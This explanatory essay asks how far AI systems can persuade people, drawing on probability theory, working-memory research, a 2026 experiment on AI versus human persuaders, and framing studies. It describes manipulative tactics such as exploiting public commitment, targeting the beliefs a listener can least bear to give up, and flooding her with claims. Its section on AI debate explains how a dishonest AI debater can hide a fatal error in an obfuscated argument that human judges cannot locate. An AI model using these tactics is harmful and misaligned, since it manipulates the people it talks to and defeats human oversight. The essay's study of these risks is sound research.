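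A persuader, such as an AI, can protect a long argument by adding a second reason to believe its weakest step. Suppose an argument needs one premise that the resident thinks 90% likely, plus either of two others that she thinks 80% likely. Adding up all three doubts (10 + 20 + 20) guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 50% likely. A finer version of the theorem, which Adams and Levine worked on in 1975, gives less weight to premises that the argument could do without. Here it halves the doubts about the two alternatives (10 + 10 + 10) and guarantees that the conclusion is at least 70% likely.

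### What argument can still do

A valid argument alone would not change the confidence of a coherent listener who already saw everything her beliefs implied, because her confidence in the conclusion would already be as high as her confidence in the premises required. The AI could change it only by giving her evidence for a premise, such as traffic counts from another city, and probability theory also limits how much that evidence can change it.

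Nobody sees everything that their beliefs imply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* describes an extreme case: someone accepts the axioms of arithmetic, but the shortest proof of a theorem she cares about has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. Ordinary cases are common too. For example, in a room of 23 people, it is more likely than not that two share a birthday. This surprises most people, although it follows from what they already accept about calendars and multiplication. When they see the calculation, they change their minds about birthdays rather than reject the premises.

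The resident has more options when the premises are less certain than multiplication. Suppose she is 95% sure of each of three premises, but only 30% sure of the conclusion because she has never put the premises together. A coherent listener with the same confidence in the premises would be at least 85% sure of the conclusion. When the AI shows her the connection, she could raise her confidence in the conclusion to 85%. She could also keep it at 30% and lower each premise to about 77%, or lower only one premise, to 40%. All of these responses are coherent, so the AI has shown her that she should revise at least one of these beliefs, but not that she should accept the conclusion.

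So the AI also has reason to influence which belief she gives up. It can do this by casting doubt on the source of her resistance. It might tell her that people tend to dislike any new charge until they get used to it, so her feeling that this one is unfair is weak evidence that it is. Martin uses a more drastic version of this strategy against Moore. He argues that evolution selects for survival and not for truth, so Moore can't be certain that his mind forms true beliefs, even about the pencil. But this doubt applies equally to the beliefs that led to it, including beliefs about evolution. The point about new charges is more useful to a persuader because it is narrower.

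Public commitment can have a similar effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who asserts a claim commits herself to standing by its logical consequences, or to withdrawing the claim if she can't defend them. If the AI gets the resident to state each premise in front of her neighbours before it reveals the conclusion, she may find it embarrassing to take one back. This part of the effect is rhetorical, because the embarrassment comes from the order of the questions and the audience.

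Revealing missed implications is probably the most promising of these methods, because most people have beliefs that support opposing conclusions. The resident may believe that people should pay for the harm they do, and also that nobody should have to pay for something that has always been free. One AI can argue validly for the charge from the first belief, and another can argue validly against it from the second. If she talks to only one of them, she may think that logic has settled the matter.

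### A repugnant conclusion in small steps

A famous argument in moral philosophy shows how people respond when each step seems acceptable and the conclusion does not. It comes from Derek Parfit. A simple version begins with a million people who have excellent lives, with a welfare score of 100 each, where any score above 0 means a life worth living. Then:

1. Add another million people with scores of 10, without taking anything from the first million. The world seems at least as good as before.
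2. Change things so that all two million people score 60. The average rises from 55 to 60 and the inequality disappears, so this seems to be an improvement.
3. Go through the same two steps again from the new starting point, each time doubling the population with people at a tenth of the current score and then bringing everyone to 60% of it.

After ten rounds, about a billion people have scores of about 0.6, and their lives are barely worth living. If "better than" carries over from each step to the next, this world is better than the first. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

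Suppose someone is 99% sure that this conclusion is false. Ten rounds involve twenty judgements, and being 95% sure of each doesn't guarantee any confidence in the conclusion, so she could say that small errors may have added up. But this defence works only if the judgements can go wrong separately. They are all very similar, so anyone who accepts the first round has little reason to reject the seventh.

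If the claims about adding people are either all true or all false, and so are the claims about levelling, the argument has three premises: one about adding people, one about levelling, and one about chains of "better than". If she is 95% confident in each, she must be at least 85% confident in the conclusion. To be only 1% confident in the conclusion, she must lower her average confidence in the premises to 67% or less. Supposing that there is an unknown mistake somewhere in a long chain is not enough to justify that much doubt.

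Even so, she can reply, as Moore did, that she is more certain the conclusion is false than that all three premises are true. Some philosophers have rejected the first premise, some the second and some the third, while others have accepted the conclusion. Parfit thought the conclusion repugnant and kept looking for a way to avoid it. The argument has changed what many philosophers believe, but often by leading them to give up a principle they would otherwise have kept.

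### Premises a listener will not give up

A critic of the ceiling argument could object that Parfit's premises are just ones people are willing to give up. A better reasoner might find premises that each listener will not give up, starting from one person's duty to her children or another's religious commitment. If a coherent listener is 99% confident in each of three premises, she must be at least 97% confident in whatever they jointly imply, so she would have to accept the conclusion if she kept all three.

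If the resident were perfectly coherent, the AI might find no persuasive premises among her existing beliefs. If she gave a conclusion a 1% chance, she would give any set of premises that implies it at most a 1% chance of all being true. However intelligent the AI was, it could not find a more probable set, so it would have to change her beliefs with new evidence. The objection therefore works only for incoherent listeners, but that includes nearly everyone.

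With real people, the search would probably succeed for some conclusions and fail for others. Many of their firmest beliefs are about ordinary particular things, like Moore's pencil, and imply little about road charges. To reach a conclusion about policy or ethics, the AI would usually need a general premise about what is fair or what causes what, and people can drop those more easily. Martin quotes a reason Moore gave for dropping them, which is that general principles about what people can know rest on particular cases, so they can't be more certain than those cases. But moral principles may not rest on cases in the same way, and some people hold a principle such as "never lie" more firmly than any judgement about a single lie.

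How firmly someone holds a belief can also change when she sees what it implies. The resident may sincerely say she would never give up the principle that people should pay for the harm they do, then reconsider when she learns that it means paying £10 a day herself.

The objection weakens the ceiling argument. According to Premise 3, a listener is free to reject a premise, but she may not be willing to, and she would find some premises much harder to reject than others. An AI that knew her well could build its argument on the beliefs it would pain her most to give up. So Premise 3 could be true even if some persuaders were much better than others at getting people to accept conclusions.

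### Persuasive but wrong philosophy

Some people worry that even a well-meaning advanced AI could argue people into serious philosophical mistakes. Researchers have no way to test an ethical theory as engineers test a bridge. If a developer improved an AI's philosophy by having philosophers grade its arguments, the training would reward arguments that convince philosophers, whether or not the arguments are correct. People might then willingly reorganise society around a theory that is badly wrong. Training could instead penalise the AI whenever it convinced graders of something known to be false, but this would require questions with known answers, and nobody can be sure that the effect would carry over to ethics.

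One reply is that what rationally persuades people tends to be true. If an AI could convince a well-informed pessimist by argument alone that an AI catastrophe is unlikely, its success would suggest that one is. Valid reasoning indeed never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. But Adams's theorem concerns how sure the listener is of the premises, and she may be sure of false ones. If she is 95% sure of each of two false premises, coherence requires her to be at least 90% sure of whatever they together imply.

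The reply also depends on how good the AI is at arguing for falsehoods. Suppose it can convince people of 90% of the true claims it argues for and 30% of the false ones. Then its success triples the odds that a claim is true. If the figures are 99% and 95%, its success hardly changes the odds. The more persuasive an AI is regardless of whether its claims are true, the less people can learn from being persuaded by it. Mathematicians have some protection because they can check a proof line by line and largely agree on the axioms. Moral philosophers can check whether an argument is valid, but they often disagree about its premises.

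Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, is more hopeful, and sees a roughly 60% chance that we could, at least in principle, create an AI that would answer the big questions of ethics correctly. One reason is that humans know things they can't directly verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old and didn't begin five minutes ago with a false appearance of age. An AI could plausibly reason in whatever way lets humans know this.

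The post also describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, see which ones did best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask those AIs philosophical questions. This would help screen out AIs that are merely persuasive, because being persuasive doesn't make an AI's forecasts correct. But Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about philosophy. Careful reflection may also only make someone's beliefs consistent, in which case a person or an AI with the wrong starting points would stay wrong.

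Some moral questions may not have a single right answer. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* gives the example of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People could extend the same values to this case in different ways and reach different verdicts, and it isn't clear that only one of them is correct. An AI could then lead the same people to either verdict through steps they found reasonable, and the verdict might depend on which considerations the AI happened to raise first.

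## How much argument a person can follow

The birthday calculation changes people's minds because they can follow it. An equally valid argument that ran to a thousand pages would persuade very few people. Premise 2 of the ceiling argument, that people can follow only short arguments, looks like the firmest of the three, since making the AI more intelligent doesn't enlarge the resident's memory. Psychologists have found that this memory is small, but they measured how much a person can think about at one moment, and an AI can spread its argument over a whole conversation.

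### About four things at once

Working memory holds information in mind while a person uses it. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the capacity of short-term memory at about seven chunks. A chunk is anything a person treats as a single unit, so the letters BBC are one chunk to most British readers but three to someone who has never heard of the broadcaster. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) says that Miller meant seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and that the real limit averages about four. The limit is clear only when people can't repeat the items to themselves or group them into bigger chunks. Cowan's later *The Magical Mystery Four* gives a range of three to five meaningful items for young adults. Psychologists still disagree about how to define and measure the resource that runs out, according to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*.

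On these figures, an argument with three premises would nearly fill the resident's working memory and leave little room for an objection. But people can hold more by chunking. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment by Chen and Cowan in which people who couldn't rehearse remembered about three chunks, whether the chunks were single words or well-learned pairs. Learning the pairs in advance therefore roughly doubled the number of words they could recall.

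A persuader can use the same trick, so a person may be able to follow an argument of twenty steps without ever holding more than three things in mind. Once the AI has convinced the resident that a charge shortened journeys in another city, she can remember that conclusion as one item and forget the traffic counts behind it. Mathematicians do this whenever they use a theorem without rechecking its proof.

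Some claims are harder to break into parts. The AI might say that the charge speeds up buses more at rush hour than at midday, which involves two variables, the charge and the time of day. It might add that the difference between rush hour and midday is larger in the centre than in the suburbs, and then that this is true in term time but not in the school holidays. The final claim involves four variables, and the resident has to consider them together to understand it.

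Halford and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested people on problems with interacting variables. Participants saw bar graphs and had to complete descriptions of how the variables interacted. They were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. The participants were 30 academics, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), so the general public would probably do no better.

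This supports a narrower version of premise 2. People can follow long arguments whose steps are simple, but not short ones in which five things depend on each other. This narrower limit may hinder honest persuaders more than dishonest ones. If the real effect of the charge depends on five interacting factors, the resident can't follow the AI's explanation unaided, but she could easily follow a false one with two factors.

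### Taking it in and giving in

In the late 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed a model that turns comprehension into a limit on persuasion. Chaiken (1980) describes the assumption that much research took from it: a feature of the speaker, message or audience matters only if it affects how well people receive the message, meaning whether they attend to it and understand it, or how far they yield to what they have received. In its simplest form, the model is

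P(persuaded) = P(receives the message) × P(yields, having received it).

The AI might have two arguments for the road charge, which I'll compare using invented numbers. The first is that buses got faster in another city. Of the people who hear it, 90% follow it, and it convinces 30% of those, so it persuades 27% overall. The second is an economic argument that each driver slows down everyone else without paying for it, so a charge set at the right level, with the proceeds returned to residents, could leave even most drivers better off. It convinces 50% of those who follow it, but only 40% do, so it persuades 20% overall. The economic argument is better, but it would persuade more people than the first only if more than 54% could follow it.

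The longer an argument is, the less likely a person is to follow all of it. If the resident has a 90% chance of following each step, her chance of following the whole argument is 59% for five steps, 35% for ten and 12% for twenty. Even if everyone who followed all twenty steps agreed, the argument would persuade only 12% of people.

Those figures fit a leaflet better than a conversation, in which an AI can ask whether a step made sense and explain it again in other words. If the second explanation also works 90% of the time, the resident has a 99% chance of following each step, and her chance of following all twenty rises to 82%. An AI can keep re-explaining much more easily than a human canvasser can, though the resident has to be patient too.

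McGuire's model also implies that the people who understand most aren't always the easiest to persuade, because they tend to be more critical. Someone who understands 30% of messages and is persuaded by 60% of those will change her mind 18% of the time. Someone who understands 90% but is persuaded by only 15% of those will change her mind less than 14% of the time. An AI that explained things very clearly might leave the first person more vulnerable. If it raised her comprehension to 90% without giving her the background knowledge to think of objections, it would persuade her 54% of the time.

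### When length looks like strength

McGuire's formula leaves out people who are persuaded by an argument they don't take in. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, sets out a theory that includes them. In this theory, people who have the motivation and the ability to think about a message judge it on its merits. When either is missing, they rely more on simple cues, such as whether the speaker is an expert or how many arguments there are. People are less able to think about a message that is hard to follow, but it can still persuade them through its cues.

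In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo gave students three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for requiring final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam. Students who thought the exam wouldn't affect them agreed more after nine arguments than after three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who expected to sit the exam responded to the arguments' content, so adding strong arguments made them agree more and adding weak ones made them agree less.

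Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, found something similar for knowledge. Longer messages were more persuasive to people who could recall little about the topic. These people seemed to follow the rule that "length implies strength", as they had few beliefs or experiences of their own to test the message against.

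More arguments can also persuade careful readers, because six good reasons make a stronger case than two. In an experiment by Chaiken, students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two. Students who didn't expect to discuss it responded to how likeable the speaker was, and the number of arguments made no clear difference to them. So when more arguments persuade more people, psychologists can't tell from that alone whether anyone was thinking about the arguments. They can find out by adding weak arguments, which should put off only the people who are paying attention.

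### Thirty-seven claims in a quarter of an hour

The best evidence on how much argument people can absorb comes from a study of whether AI can beat expert persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, and preregistered each one by recording their plans before collecting data. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text with an AI or a human, without being told which.

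The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament and debaters who had competed at world championship level. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real participants and could win £1,000 bonuses. AI still beat them by 6.0 points. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. Persuaders within each group differed little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and none outperformed the AI.

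The researchers suspected that the AI was winning because it produced more text in a given time. To test this, they made some of the AI systems write short messages and wait before sending them.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before a message | Points behind unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
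| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 second | 0 |

At human length and speed, the AI tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points after rounding.

The slower AI also made fewer fact-checkable claims, about 12 per conversation compared with 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness (R² = 0.89). Counting only accurate claims reduced this to 75%. After Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

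Participants' ratings of their partners are consistent with this. Constraining the AI lowered its scores for strength of argument and for how much people had learned by about 12 points each. Its scores for making people feel understood and for being enjoyable to talk to fell by only 6 or 7 points, and it seemed more human when it wrote less.

This result is mixed for the ceiling argument. The tie suggests that, word for word, these AI systems argued about as well as coached champions and no better, which is roughly what step 4 predicts. But if premise 2 were right, we would expect the extra text to be wasted. Six messages of 294 words come to nearly 1,800 words, against about 320 from a debater, and people who received the longer version changed their views more. The debaters seem to have run out of typing time well before they reached the limit of how far their listeners could be persuaded.

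The experiment may have understated how fast people can argue, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. A debater with prepared paragraphs might close some of the gap, which would mean that part of the AI's advantage came from having material ready. The tie is also weak evidence about what a more intelligent AI could do in 55 words. The researchers imposed the word limit on general-purpose systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no special training in very short persuasion, and stronger systems have come out since.

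AI was also more persuasive than professional fundraisers. In the third experiment, it beat 19 canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations, by 5.9 points. In the fourth, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. However, people rated it higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, including some that have little to do with facts, so it is harder to attribute this result to the number of claims.

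By the follow-up survey, AI's effect on policy attitudes had fallen to 1.9 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers offered people a new £1 bonus and could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

### Why more claims might persuade more

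Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the link between claims and persuasion, but say their data can't distinguish between them. Each explanation implies something different about premise 2.

Claims might simply add up, with each one moving the resident a little. She would still have to understand a claim for it to move her, but she wouldn't have to hold 37 claims in mind together. She could read one, adjust her view slightly and forget it, so the four-chunk limit on working memory would matter much less than how fast she reads and how long she pays attention.

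Or a longer list might be more likely to include the one claim that matters to her. She might skim past the tram, the air quality and the city's finances, then stop at a sentence about ambulances because her father has a heart condition. If so, she needs to understand only that claim and recognise the others as irrelevant.

The formula for the best of N arguments gives a rough estimate of how much claims would have to vary in their effect on one person to explain the 4.2 points that the constrained AI lost. If those effects follow a bell curve, the best of 12 claims should be about 1.6 standard deviations above average and the best of 37 about 2.1. For that difference of half a standard deviation to account for the loss, the standard deviation would have to be about 8 points. That is much larger than the spread among political ads, but the ad figures are averages over many viewers, so they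 don't show how well an ad fits any one of them.

The remaining possibility is that the resident sees a long, detailed reply and concludes from its length and detail that there must be a strong case for the charge. Her comprehension then doesn't limit how persuasive the reply can be. A reply she can't follow may even persuade her more than one she can, because she won't notice which claims are weak.

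The study also found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about equally strong links to persuasion. This is weak evidence for the cue explanation, because a false claim that sounds plausible could add to a total, or happen to suit a particular listener, just as a true one could. The follow-up provides slightly better evidence, which goes against the cue explanation. Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that changes of mind based on cues fade faster than those based on thinking about the arguments. If the AI's volume had worked mostly as a cue, its effect should have faded faster than the debaters' and canvassers' did. Instead, AI kept 14% of its original effect and humans kept 5%, though both estimates are imprecise.

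Researchers could settle much of this by repeating the 1984 experiment with an AI. The AI would make 37 claims in every conversation, giving some participants strong claims and others weak ones. If both versions were equally persuasive, people would be responding to the number of claims rather than their strength.

### How far the trend can go

A logarithmic relation means that each doubling of the number of claims adds the same number of points. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, and the unconstrained AI's lead over the constrained one was 4.2 points, so each doubling added

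4.2 ÷ log₂(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.6 points.

This is a rough slope from two of the 13 groups, and it assumes that the number of claims caused the whole difference. If it held for more claims, the results would be as follows. The reading times assume that each claim still takes about 48 words and that people read 240 words a minute.

| Claims in a conversation | Extra effect compared with 37 claims | Time needed just to read them |
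|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0 | 7 minutes |
| 74 | 2.6 points | 15 minutes |
| 148 | 5.2 points | 29 minutes |
| 592 | 10.4 points | about 2 hours |

The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, including the time participants spent writing their own replies. That leaves room to double the number of claims at most once more. An AI that cut each claim to a 15-word sentence could fit in about 220 claims and gain nearly 7 points, if people were willing to read them all. That would raise the unconstrained AI's average effect from 13.9 points to about 21, which is well above what any human achieved in the experiments but far too little to turn most opponents into firm supporters.

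Even this extrapolation is generous. With only thirteen averages, we can't tell a logarithm from a curve that flattens soon after the last data point. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a rapid stream of claims could overwhelm people with information. The AI would also run out of good material, since there are only so many relevant facts about a road charge, and it presumably uses many of the best ones early.

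The resident's reading speed therefore limits throughput long before the AI's ability to produce text does. An AI can write a million words while she reads one page. Once she is reading as fast as she can, the AI can only improve by choosing better claims, and the 2026 systems chose claims about as well as coached humans did. This leaves open whether other kinds of message, such as stories or appeals to her values, might move her further, and whether she would read any of it without being paid.

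### Errors that nobody can find

Limits on comprehension also make people easier to mislead, because they can't check an argument they can't follow. Participants in the 2026 experiments were bad at spotting false claims even when they could presumably understand them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

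A mistake in a long chain of reasoning can be much harder to find than a false statistic, which the resident could look up afterwards. AI safety researchers ran into this problem while studying debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AIs argue for opposing answers and a human judges, in the hope that the honest one can always expose the other's mistakes. Since the judge can't follow a very long argument, one debater breaks its case into parts, the opponent picks a part to dispute, and they repeat this until the point in dispute is small enough for the judge to decide.

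Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, report on tests of this method with human debaters and judges. They found ways to block several tricks, such as using an ambiguous word and choosing its meaning later to suit the opponent's reply. But they had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that no one had a practical way to locate.

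Writing out every step for the judge may not be possible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument can be short enough for an AI to check but impossibly long in a form a human can check. If translating an argument for a human cubed its number of steps, a 1,000-step argument would become a billion steps long, and a judge checking one step a second would need about 32 years to finish.

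*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses an example from Barnes about prime numbers. A computer can quickly show that a number hundreds of digits long isn't prime, but finding its factors may be impractical. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into a hundred ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest opponent knows that at least one of these hundred claims is false, but not which. If only one is false and the opponent picks at random, it has a 1% chance of finding it. Cross-examining the dishonest debater won't help, because it doesn't know where the factor is either.

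Each claim looks 99% likely to the judge, but Adams's theorem shows that a hundred such claims guarantee nothing about the conclusion. Good long arguments also have many slightly doubtful parts, so a judge who rejects every argument that the opponent says has a mistake somewhere will reject good ones too. But if the judge requires the opponent to show the mistake, the judge will accept bad arguments.

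Prover-estimator debate reduces the problem by not requiring the opponent to find the error. One AI, the prover, breaks the question into parts, and another, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true. In the example, the estimator can say 99% for every range, which allows for one false claim among the hundred, so it doesn't have to conclude that the number is prime. To win, the prover has to show that one of these estimates is wrong, but it doesn't know any better than the estimator where the factor is. If the prover divides one of the ranges into a hundred smaller ones and hides the error again, the estimator's probabilities will be off by at most 1 in 10,000.

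The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win this game without being much more capable than its opponent. The main one is that the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the answer. An honest argument that depends on a thousand delicate steps might not be stable. The proof concerns idealised debaters, so it doesn't show how often arguments about road charges or ethics would be stable enough.

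The resident usually faces one AI with no opponent. If it tells her that a 400-page traffic model supports the charge, she won't follow the model, but she may still believe the result. Most people who believe Fermat's Last Theorem have never read the proof, which is over a hundred pages long, but they trust the mathematicians who have. They accept the long argument's conclusion because of a short one, the argument from expert opinion. An AI can use that short argument even if premise 2 is true, though the resident can ask who else has checked the model.

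## What rhetoric and framing are, and how far they move people

Even if the resident won't read the 400-page traffic model, the AI can choose how to describe its result. According to the rival of the ceiling argument, such choices can move people much further than reasons can. But "rhetoric" and "framing" cover several devices, and some consist largely of reasons.

### Which devices give reasons

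Equivalence framing means describing the same facts in different but logically equivalent words, such as saying that nine households in ten would pay nothing rather than that one in ten would pay. If driving in costs £10 at rush hour and £6 at other times, the AI can call the difference a £4 discount for avoiding rush hour or a £4 surcharge for travelling in it. The resident may still learn something from the choice of words, because an official who talks about the households that pay nothing probably thinks that few will pay. Someone who knows little about road charges could reasonably take that into account.

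Emphasis framing highlights some considerations about an issue and leaves others in the background. The AI might call the charge a clean-air measure, while an opponent calls it a tax on going to work. Both descriptions give reasons. "Clean-air measure" is a compressed argument from consequences, and the resident can reject its premise by denying that the charge would clean the air. She can also accept the premise and reply that the charge is still a tax on going to work.

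The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that frames can supply reasons. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, repeats his example of Agamemnon, who can see killing his daughter as obeying the goddess Artemis or as murder. Both descriptions fit the act, but they give him different reasons for and against it. Bermúdez concludes that a person can rationally judge an act differently under two descriptions, even when they know that both describe the same act.

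A narrative persuades through a story. The AI could tell the resident about a nurse who is late for her shift every morning because her bus gets stuck in traffic. This is an argument from example, and the resident could ask whether the nurse's case is typical. But the resident may not think to ask, because the AI never said it was.

Aristotle's account suggests that appeals to character and emotion often contain reasons too. A mayor who drives to work every day might promise to pay the charge herself, or the AI might describe children breathing exhaust fumes outside the school on the resident's street. But a film about the charge set to ominous music might alarm the resident without giving her anything to question.

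So the claim that framing isn't subject to the limits on argument fits equivalence framing, music and tone of voice, but not most emphasis frames or many stories. Kühberger cites a count of 380 framing studies from 1997 to 2007. About 60% used emphasis frames and about 20% used equivalence frames. Much of the evidence that framing persuades people is therefore also evidence that arguments do.

### Six hundred lives

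In the best-known experiment on equivalence framing, Tversky and Kahneman (1981, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*) asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read the same outcomes described as deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Of these students, 22% chose the first programme.

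Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, which says that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and become less sensitive to each further gain or loss. In a later version of the theory, the value of saving x lives is x to the power 0.88. Saving 600 people then feels about 2.6 times as good as saving 200, so a one-third chance of it is worth only 88% as much as saving 200 for certain. Similarly, 600 deaths feel about 1.43 times as bad as 400, so a two-thirds chance of them feels only 95% as bad as 400 certain deaths. The safe programme therefore looks better when people think about lives saved, and the gamble looks better when they think about deaths. (This leaves out the theory's separate adjustment for how people treat probabilities.)

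The psychologist David Mandel suggested that the two wordings might not be equivalent. If people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", the safe programme really does sound better in the first version. Joe and Leif (2013) tested this in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, by making the wording precise, and still found the effect.

Later studies have confirmed the effect but found it smaller than the original study did. In Kühberger's meta-analysis of more than 40 studies that used similar problems, on average 63% of people chose the safe option when they read about gains and 41% when they read about losses. The gap was 22 percentage points, compared with 50 in 1981.

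Researchers often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. A 2018 meta-analysis of many kinds of risky choice put the gap at 0.52 after correcting for unpublished results. A replication of the disease problem in many laboratories found 0.60, and a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found about the same, so the effect has held up better than most in psychology.

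These figures exaggerate what a persuader gains by choosing a good wording, because they measure the distance between two opposite wordings. Measuring the effect of one wording requires a neutral description as a control. The political scientist James Druckman tried one in 2001, telling people that "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the framing effect disappeared. Kühberger treats this as preliminary evidence that people without a frame split about evenly between the programmes. If so, on average, wording about gains moves people 13 points from neutral, and wording about losses moves them 9 points the other way.

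Equivalence framing also has a much smaller effect in ordinary persuasive messages. Health campaigns can stress the benefits of doing something, such as having a cancer test, or the downsides of not doing it. Kühberger reports that this choice makes a difference of only about 0.10 standard deviations. A meta-analysis of 25 studies on food found that describing products by what people gain rather than lose had a large effect on attitudes (0.82) but almost none on what people intended to do (0.05).

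### Why framing might escape the limits

The case for thinking that framing can go further than argument rests on four differences between them.

An equivalence frame needs no new premise, so the resident can't protect herself by rejecting premises. But the frame also gives her almost no new information about the charge, so it has to work by changing how she weighs facts she already has. That should be easiest when she has no settled view. In the disease problem, both programmes save 200 people on average, and the disease is imaginary, so people have no long-held opinion about it. But the effect doesn't depend entirely on the options being so evenly matched. Kühberger describes a large study that varied the stakes, the probabilities and the subject, and sometimes made one option better on average. The gap still averaged about 26 points.

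People also absorb a frame with little effort, so limits on working memory hardly matter. Some experiments have found that framing has larger effects when people have to hurry and smaller ones when they have to think carefully. But intelligence and education don't seem to reliably protect people. Kühberger finds no consistent link between people's thinking styles and how easily frames sway them, and even skill with numbers makes little difference. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and doctors. But an opponent's frame is just as easy to absorb. If the AI can change the resident's view in five seconds by mentioning the nine households that pay nothing, a neighbour can presumably change it back just as quickly by mentioning the tenth.

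Frames are also hard to notice. Tversky and Kahneman write that people are normally unaware of alternative frames and of how these might affect their preferences. The resident might recognise a bad argument, but she is unlikely to wonder how she would have felt about "one in ten". This helps a persuader by making people less likely to resist a frame, but it doesn't change how far the frame would move them if they didn't resist.

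Being easily swayed by framing does not appear to be a general weakness that an AI could detect and exploit. In *Are all Framing Effects Created Equal*, Thibodeau and Flusberg gave people in the United States and India both a risky choice like the disease problem and a task framed with a metaphor. Their responses to one were unrelated to their responses to the other. An AI that learned which numbers sway the resident would still have to find out which metaphors do.

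The remaining difference is that a frame gives the listener nothing definite to rebut. "Nine in ten would pay nothing" is true, so she can't answer it by calling it false. She can answer by describing the facts another way, and sometimes this settles the matter completely. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

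Most people (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss, and only 3% took the risky gain and the sure loss. But the popular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them chose the better pair.

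The disease problem can't be resolved this way. Someone who sees both versions learns that her preference depended on the wording, but not which preference to keep. Tversky and Kahneman say that people in this position want their preferences not to depend on the frame, but are often unsure how to achieve this. A persuader can exploit that uncertainty, but so can anyone who speaks afterward.

### Frames in political argument

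In politics, people have many more chances to hear a rival description. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects on attitudes were small in the more realistic experiments, where people met competing frames.

In a well-known experiment of this kind, published in 2007, Dennis Chong and Druckman found that opposing frames of similar strength tended to cancel out, and that a frame's strength mattered more than how often people heard it. If repetition had mattered more, an AI could have won simply by sending more messages. In a 2001 experiment, Druckman found that frames shifted opinion only when they came from a source people thought credible. People therefore seem to check who is framing an issue, even if they don't notice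 the frame itself.

Chong and Druckman reported in 2010 that when people heard opposing frames at different times, they usually gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. If an AI frames the charge favourably to the resident in March, that may have little effect on her vote in May, unless the AI can reach her again just before she votes.

Framing may be least persuasive on highly contested issues. *Reality Bites* (Bechtel, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey experiment run during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters moved closer to the position of the party they already supported, whichever side the frame favored. A frame that strengthens existing loyalties may help a campaign turn out its supporters, but it won't win over the other side.

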